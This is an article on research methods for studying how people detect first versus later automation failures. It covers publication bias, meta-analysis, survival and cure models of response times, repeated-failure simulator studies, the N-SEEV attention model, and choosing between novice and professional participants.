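Publication bias arises when a study's result affects whether it is published. It is a particular problem for meta-analyses that code results by significance, because significance both raises a study's chance of publication and determines its score. In a hundred two-condition experiments with 29% power, about 29 would be significant, and the average tau would be −.29. If journals published all 29 but only a third of the others, the average among the published experiments would be −.55.

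Onnasch and colleagues reduced this risk by asking other researchers for technical reports that publishers did not distribute and by including one study still in preparation. But they could not use the usual statistical checks, which need an effect size and a standard error from every study.

The most common check is a funnel plot, a graph of each study's effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely and evenly around the average, while large ones should lie close to it. If small studies with unimpressive results are missing, one side of the funnel has a gap. Egger's test looks for the same asymmetry by fitting a line:

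effect / standard error = a + b × (1 / standard error)

If small and large studies estimate the same effect, a should be close to zero. A value far from zero can indicate missing studies, but it can also arise because small studies used harder failures or more realistic simulators. The test has little power when there are few studies.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, planned both checks for a meta-analysis of 35 studies of adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine as conditions change. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, adaptive automation improved safety and failure management by about 0.30 standard deviations (95% interval 0.05 to 0.55). This outcome mixes responses to failures with scores for situation awareness. When a study measured people repeatedly, Johnson generally used the result from the end of the task or a test after it. That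 is reasonable for judging a system people are used to, but it favours later failures over the first.

Selective reporting within published papers is a subtler bias that affects the first-failure effect in particular. Many experiments include several failures, and researchers can choose whether to report results by order or as one average. In a hypothetical case, 100 experiments look for a first-failure effect that does not exist, and their estimates are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 15 points. If researchers report order only when the first failure was at least ten points worse, about 25 experiments will report it, with an average effect of 19 points. A search for unpublished studies would not reveal this problem, because all 100 experiments might be in print.

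### What would a direct meta-analysis need?

No published meta-analysis appears to have compared first with later automation failures within each study. If one group faced the failure as their first and another faced it as a later one, an analyst needs the size of each group and the number of people in it who missed the failure. If the same people faced both failures, the analyst needs to know how many missed both, only the first, only the later one, or neither, because the two miss rates alone are not enough to calculate the precision of a paired comparison.

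The analyst also has to know the type of failure, the run length, the time on task, what participants knew beforehand and how long they had to respond. For example, Thackray and Touchstone's counts are complete, but the aid's second failure came more than an hour after its first.

Two experiments with the life-support task come closer, because people with and without an earlier failure faced the critical failure at a similar point in the session. The groups differed by 16 points in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment and by 62 points in Bahner and colleagues'. Weighting each study by the inverse of its squared standard error gives a pooled difference of 22 points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 35.

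That calculation assumes that both experiments estimate the same effect, which is doubtful, since one used wrong advice and the other a missing alarm. The two differences are further apart than chance would readily explain (p = .01). A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to vary between studies:

weight = 1 / (SE² + variance between studies)

The estimated standard deviation between the two studies is about 30 points. The pooled difference becomes 36 points, but the interval now runs from −9 to 81. Each study supports a first-failure effect, but together they give almost no information about its average size across tasks.

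More studies would help even if each were small. With 25 people per group, miss rates of 48% and 29%, and an effect that varies between studies with a standard deviation of 15 points, a meta-analysis would need about nine experiments to reach 80% power. That is about 450 people, compared with about 200 if the effect were the same in every study.

Some of the data may already exist. Schuler suggested asking researchers for their raw data so that an analyst could study individuals instead of averages over experiments. If the computer logged every trial, the analyst could find each person's first failure, count the correct trials before it and compare that failure with later ones of the same type, even if the original paper didn't mention order. Experiments with highly unreliable aids would be less useful, because an aid that is right 70% of the time makes its first error on average at about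 the third trial, before anyone has had time to rely on it.

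## Which designs and measures get more from a single failure?

Scoring only whether each person detected or missed the failure captures one fact about their response. Most simulators also log when people respond, and often what they looked at beforehand. Using these logs costs much less than recruiting more participants.

### Recording when people respond

In an earlier example, six of 12 people missed a first failure and four of 12 missed a later one, which gave a p-value of .68. Suppose the time limit was 20 seconds and the log contains these invented response times:

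| | Response times (seconds) | No response by 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | 7, 10, 12, 14, 17, 19 | 6 people |
| Later failure | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 | 4 people |

It took 19 seconds for half of the first-failure group to respond, but only 8 seconds for half of the people facing a later failure. In a car, an 11-second delay could cause a crash, but the miss rates of 50% and 33% don't show this delay.

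Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I* that these patients' survival times are censored, which means they are known only to be longer than the time observed. Likewise, a participant who has not responded after 20 seconds has a response time of "more than 20 seconds". Panis, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data*, recommend treating response times this way in psychological experiments and warn that discarding people who don't respond can make the average time look too short. In the example, ten of the 24 people would be discarded.

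If the experimenter observes everyone for the full 20 seconds, the detection curve is simply the share of people who have responded by each moment. If some observations end early, the Kaplan–Meier method updates the share who have not responded each time somebody does:

new share = old share × (1 − number responding / number still under observation)

Suppose the simulator breaks down after 11 seconds for one of the six people who had not responded to a first failure. At that point, 10 of the 12 people, or 83.3%, have not responded. Nine remain under observation, and four of them respond one at a time. The share who have not responded falls to 83.3% × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6, or 46.3%. The person whose simulator broke down counts only for the 11 seconds of observation.

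This method assumes that people whose observation ends early would have responded at the same rate as those who remain. That is reasonable when a breakdown ends the observation, but not when an early crash does, because the driver may have been looking away. Wrong advice causes a similar problem because accepting it ends the trial. Panis and colleagues advise against analysing correct responses while treating errors as ordinary censoring, because the two kinds of response compete. Plotting acceptances and rejections as separate outcomes is better.

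Comparing whole curves also makes the result less dependent on the time limit. A researcher could otherwise choose the limit after seeing the data to get the conclusion they wanted. In the example, a limit of nine seconds gives 11 misses against five (p = .027 by Fisher's test), a limit of ten seconds gives 10 against five (p = .089), and a limit of 20 seconds gives p = .68.

The logrank test is the most common test for comparing curves. At each response, it calculates how many responses to expect in each group if the groups did not differ, given how many people are still waiting. Over the 20 seconds, the first-failure group made six responses (8.7 expected) and the later-failure group made eight (5.3 expected), which gives p = .14. A rank-sum test, which ranks everyone from fastest to slowest and ties the ten non-responders for last place, gives p = .055. The rank-sum test is more sensitive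 here because the difference arises early and the first-failure group partly catches up. Clark and colleagues advise researchers who use a test other than the logrank to justify it in the protocol. Choosing the test after seeing the results would be no better than choosing the time limit after seeing them.

Response times help most when a failure delays people's responses. If everyone either responds at once or never does, response times add almost no information beyond the miss rate.

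People sometimes intervene for reasons unrelated to the failure, so a response does not always mean they detected it. In research on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice an unexpected object while busy with another task, each person can also be surprised only once. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested about 25,000 people online and, in some experiments, showed part of the sample no unexpected object. In the last experiment, 7.2% of these people still said they had noticed something, compared with 71% of those who had seen an object appear. An automation experiment could likewise include a group with no failure at the critical moment to measure how often people intervene anyway.

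In Nartker and colleagues' first experiment, people who said they had noticed nothing also had to guess which side of the screen an extra line had appeared on, and 63.6% were right. If some knew the side and the rest guessed, about 27% knew. Or everyone may have had a little information. The researchers pooled each person's single answer as if they all came from one "super subject", which measures the group's sensitivity but not any individual's. After a missed failure, an experimenter could similarly ask which of two readings had been abnormal. Accuracy above chance would suggest that some people had taken in the evidence without acting on it.

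### People who would never respond

Some of the six people who did not respond to a first failure within 20 seconds might have done so after 25 seconds. Others might never have responded, perhaps because they had stopped monitoring altogether. Medical statisticians use cure models for populations in which some people will never have the event, however long the study lasts, as *No cure for cure models* explains. Applied to failures, the model is

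share with no response by time t = c + (1 − c) × S(t)

Here c is the share of people who would never respond, and S(t) is the share of the others who have not responded by time t. If c is 30% and half of the others have responded by ten seconds, 65% of the whole group have not responded by then.

*A Weibull mixture cure frailty model for high-dimensional covariates* describes the usual sign that some people will never respond, a long flat stretch at the end of the curve. In the example, nobody in the later-failure group responds between 11 and 20 seconds, so some of that group might never respond, although four people are too few to say. People in the first-failure group are still responding at 19 seconds. Their curve has not levelled off, so the experiment ended too soon to estimate the share who would never respond. *Identification of Risk Factors for Relapse in Childhood Leukemia* notes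 that cure models need sufficiently long follow-up, which is hard to provide when a collision ends the trial.

A long flat stretch in the curve may mean that some people will never have the event. *survextrap*, an article on software for extrapolating survival curves, points out that the same curve arises if everyone's chance of having the event declines towards zero. In a control room, a few operators may have stopped watching, or all of them may gradually come to see the abnormal reading as normal. Response times cannot distinguish these explanations, but records of where people looked might.

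### What people check before the failure

Eye trackers and computer logs provide many observations per person. If someone fully checks 90% of an aid's diagnoses, a single trial shows only whether they fully checked that one. Over 18 trials, the standard error of their checking rate is about seven percentage points. Panis and colleagues add that a time-to-event analysis can include measures that change from moment to moment, such as gaze. A researcher could estimate how much more likely drivers are to respond in the next second if they are looking at the road.

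However, these are repeated observations of a supposed cause of misses, and the miss itself still happens only once. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, for example, readings stayed hidden until a participant clicked on them, so the computer could log every check of the aid's 18 correct diagnoses. With only 14 people per group, the researchers found that people with the most automated aid skipped more of the steps needed to verify the most complex faults.

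When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, five of the 14 people in that group followed it, compared with six of 14 and seven of 14 in the groups with simpler aids. The checking data might have suggested that group would make more errors than the others. These numbers are too small to show that the groups were equally vulnerable, but they do not support using the checking rate as a substitute for the miss rate.

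Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Those who followed it and those who caught the error had spent equally long on each reading while the aid was still correct, but only those who caught the error slowed down at the failure. Data on checks and gaze can therefore show that someone had no chance of detecting a failure, but not that someone who looked at the evidence understood it.

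### Repeating the failure

Another way to get more data is to repeat the failure, although it is then no longer a surprise. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Callum Mole and colleagues (2020) tested 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds in a driving simulator. Each completed 192 trials of 15 seconds. The automation steered around a bend for several seconds, then began turning slightly too much or too little without warning. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. In half the trials, they also had to listen for target letters.

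The researchers defined the severity of a failure as the time the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing, which ranged from about 2 to nearly 20 seconds. Their main measure was the safety margin, the part of this time that remained when the driver took over. Without the listening task, the average was

margin in seconds = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available

With four seconds available, the average driver took over after about 2.2 seconds, leaving 1.8. With two seconds available, the average driver took over after about 0.95 seconds, leaving 1.05. The 95% interval for the 0.36 estimate runs from 0.32 to 0.41. No experiment with 20 single failures could come close to that precision.

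The estimate comes from a hierarchical model, which fits a separate line for each driver but assumes that all the lines come from one population. Each driver's estimate therefore draws on the other drivers' data, which makes it more stable. The model also allows a driver's responses to scatter more widely around their line when more time is available. If a trial ended before the driver took over, the model treats the response as censored.

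Because each driver had so many trials, the model could separate variation within drivers from variation between them, which a single yes-or-no result combines. About 61% of the spread in its predictions came from differences among each driver's own responses, and about 35% came from differences between drivers. For these failures, finding and retraining slow drivers would therefore address the smaller source of variation. But the sample was small, and the split could be different for a failure that drivers do not expect.

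Every trial contained a steering error, though some were negligible, so drivers soon had good reason to expect one. For failures that left drivers two seconds, the model predicted that the car would leave the road 1.3% of the time, or 4.4% with the listening task. Mole and colleagues called their predictions a best case. To illustrate the effect of surprise, they added a one-second delay. Their hundreds of precise measurements could not supply this figure, so they took it from research on takeovers that the car requests. With the delay, the model predicted that the car would leave the road in more than 75% of failures on two typical bends, one on a rural road and one on a motorway.

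Repetition also suits failures that have no clear starting moment. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026), by Cheng Tan and colleagues, analyses an experiment in which people used an aid to inspect phone screens for scratches. The aid was initially right 75% or 90% of the time, and its reliability then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants worked through 12 scenarios of up to 100 trials each, pressing a button if they thought reliability had declined.

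The researchers calculated how far reliability had to fall for the model to give a 50% chance of a report. After 100 trials, this threshold was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%, so a fall seemed harder to notice in the more reliable aid.

The model's other figures suggest a different explanation. When reliability had not fallen, a typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a decline in the less reliable aid, compared with 9% for the more reliable one. When it had fallen by 10 points, the chances were 91% and 94%. People using the less reliable aid were therefore more inclined to report a decline but no better at recognising a real one. The task also differed between the two aids, because a 10-point fall doubles the errors of an aid that starts at 90% reliability but increases the errors of one that starts at 75% by 40%.

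The thresholds for short periods are less reliable. The thresholds after 20 trials were 18 and 16 points, well above the largest fall anyone experienced. The analysis also counted each scenario five times, after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials, so a person who had reported a decline by trial 20 counted as a "yes" all five times. The model allows for differences between people but not for this repetition, so its intervals are probably too narrow. Modelling the chance of a first report in each period, among people who had not yet made one, would avoid this problem.

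Participants knew to look for a decline, so the thresholds apply to alert supervisors. A supervisor who trusts the aid completely might notice only a much larger decline.

### Computer models where data are scarce

Researchers can't test pilots in a cockpit that hasn't been built, so they sometimes simulate the pilots. The N-SEEV model of visual attention, by Wickens and colleagues, is named after noticing and four influences on it: salience, expectancy, effort and value. A simulated eye moves around the cockpit, and it tends to go to places that stand out, change often or matter to the task, and to avoid long movements. The program records how long the eye takes to reach an event that occurs during the simulation. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a range of noticing times, and any time longer than 7.5 seconds counts as a miss.

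The team compared the model with six pooled miss rates from the flight-simulator studies. These formed three pairs: events outside or inside the cockpit, first or later events, and flights with or without a highway-in-the-sky display. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was .73, and all six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rates.

Six points are a weak test of the model. The 95% interval for a correlation of .73 runs from −.20 to .97, so the data are compatible with anything from a useless model to a nearly perfect one. The six miss rates also share data. The 23% for later events outside the cockpit is used in two of the pairs, and the 50% for first outside events comes largely from the same flights as the rates with and without the highway display. Wickens and colleagues had also chosen contrasts with large effects and partly fitted the 7.5-second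 limit to the same miss rates.

The model did worst on the contrast closest to the first-failure effect. The observed difference between first and later outside events was 27 points, about 2.7 times what the model predicted. The researchers suggested that a steeper drop in expectancy near zero would have improved the fit, but adjusting the model to fit a known difference would not test the model.

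The part of the model that predicts where people look has much better support, because gaze data are plentiful. In a set of light-aircraft studies, it explained more than 90% of the variation in how pilots divided their gaze between areas. Wickens and colleagues' review of pilot-error models therefore recommended modelling what comes before an error, such as lapses of attention or high workload.

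N-SEEV is most useful for deciding what to test first. It predicted that pilots who monitor a traffic display to keep clear of other aircraft would miss 52% of truly surprising events outside, and 83% if they were also dealing with an engine failure. The exact figures deserve little confidence, but the prediction is a good reason to test this procedure with real pilots.

### A design that isolates being first

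A good design would extend the comparison that Reichenbach and colleagues made, between people with and without an earlier failure, to two types of failure. Suppose participants use an aid that raises alarms and diagnoses faults. Failure A is a wrong diagnosis and failure B is a missing alarm. The experimenter randomly assigns people to four sequences:

| Sequence | Minutes 10–20 | Minutes 45–60 |
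|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | A |
| 2 | No failure | B |
| 3 | B | A |
| 4 | A | B |

The computer randomly picks the moment of each failure within these periods. Everyone who has an early failure hears about it as soon as it ends, so the analysis can include all participants.

The estimate of the first-failure effect uses only the late failures and averages two differences in miss rate: sequence 1 minus sequence 3, and sequence 2 minus sequence 4. Each difference compares the same type of failure after the same time on task. Failure A is the first failure in both sequence 4, where it comes early, and sequence 1, where it comes late, so comparing its miss rates in the two sequences shows whether first failures become harder to catch after a longer reliable run.

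A second set of participants should go through the same four sequences of faults without the aid, because having met one rare fault may help them with the next one too. If the gap is 19 points with the aid and 6 without it, about 13 points come from something specific to the automation.

Each failure type needs several scenarios, perhaps ten, and every scenario should appear equally often in the sequences that the researchers compare.

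With miss rates of 48% and 29%, about 50 people in each sequence would be enough to detect the first-failure effect among users of the aid, if the effect is similar across scenarios. About 750 people in total would be needed to show that the effect is larger with the aid than without it, even if the manual group showed no effect. The researchers should fix the number of people beforehand, along with the time limit, statistical test and exclusion rules. If they test the data after every fifth of the sample and stop at the first significant result, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%.

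Finally, they should publish each person's sequence, scenario, response time and checks, along with the exact instructions. Mole and colleagues released their raw data, analysis scripts and experiment code. Tan and colleagues calculated their thresholds by reanalysing the raw data of an earlier experiment, which was designed to find out when people noticed a decline rather than how large it had to be for them to notice.

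Even this design would not separate some influences. The comparison measures the combined effect of everything that an early failure changes, including knowledge, practice and the interrupted run of successes. It also measures only the benefit of having met the other type of failure, unless the researchers add the sequences A then A and B then B. The comparison of early and late first failures still confounds run length with time on task, and the measured effect would still be smaller if participants expected a failure.

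### Novices online or professionals in simulators?

An experiment with 750 people is realistic with students or online volunteers but not with airline pilots. Researchers who want to know about pilots therefore have to choose between a precise estimate from other people and an imprecise one from pilots.

By a rough calculation, a study with 1,000 novices per group estimates the effect for professionals better than a study with 12 professionals per group, unless the true effect differs between the two populations by more than about 19 percentage points. If the miss rates in the two groups compared in each study are 48% and 29%, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points for the novice study and about 20 for the professional study. If the true effect differed by 10 points between novices and professionals, the novice result would typically be off by about 10 points as an estimate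 for professionals, and the professional result by about 20.

That favours novices more than many practitioners might expect, but nobody knows how much the populations differ, and testing more novices will not show this. The difference could be large for tasks that take years to learn. Online sessions also tend to be short. In the experiments by Nartker and colleagues, the unexpected object appeared on the third or fourth trial, so participants had no time to come to rely on anything. Manzey and colleagues point out that reliance on automation develops over months and years in real work, whereas even laboratory experiments have to reproduce it within hours.

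Professionals are not always suitable participants either. Wickens and colleagues note that today's pilots may have no experience with the systems and procedures being assessed, and so may not be typical of the pilots who will eventually use them.

Large samples are most useful for detecting small differences. *Some See It, Some Don't*, a large online study of inattentional blindness, tested whether personality predicts who notices an unexpected object. Only openness did, and its effect was so small that a study of 20 pilots would probably have missed it.

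It makes sense to use novices to test whether being first matters and what changes the effect, and professionals to estimate how often trained people miss a failure in a realistic setting. Laboratories can run larger studies of professionals by cooperating. If eight simulator centres each tested 12 pilots per group with the same protocol, they would have 96 per group in total, close to the 99 needed to detect a difference of 19 points. If each centre also tested some novices and a few of its pilots on a simplified version of the task, researchers could begin to measure how far results from novices apply to professionals.
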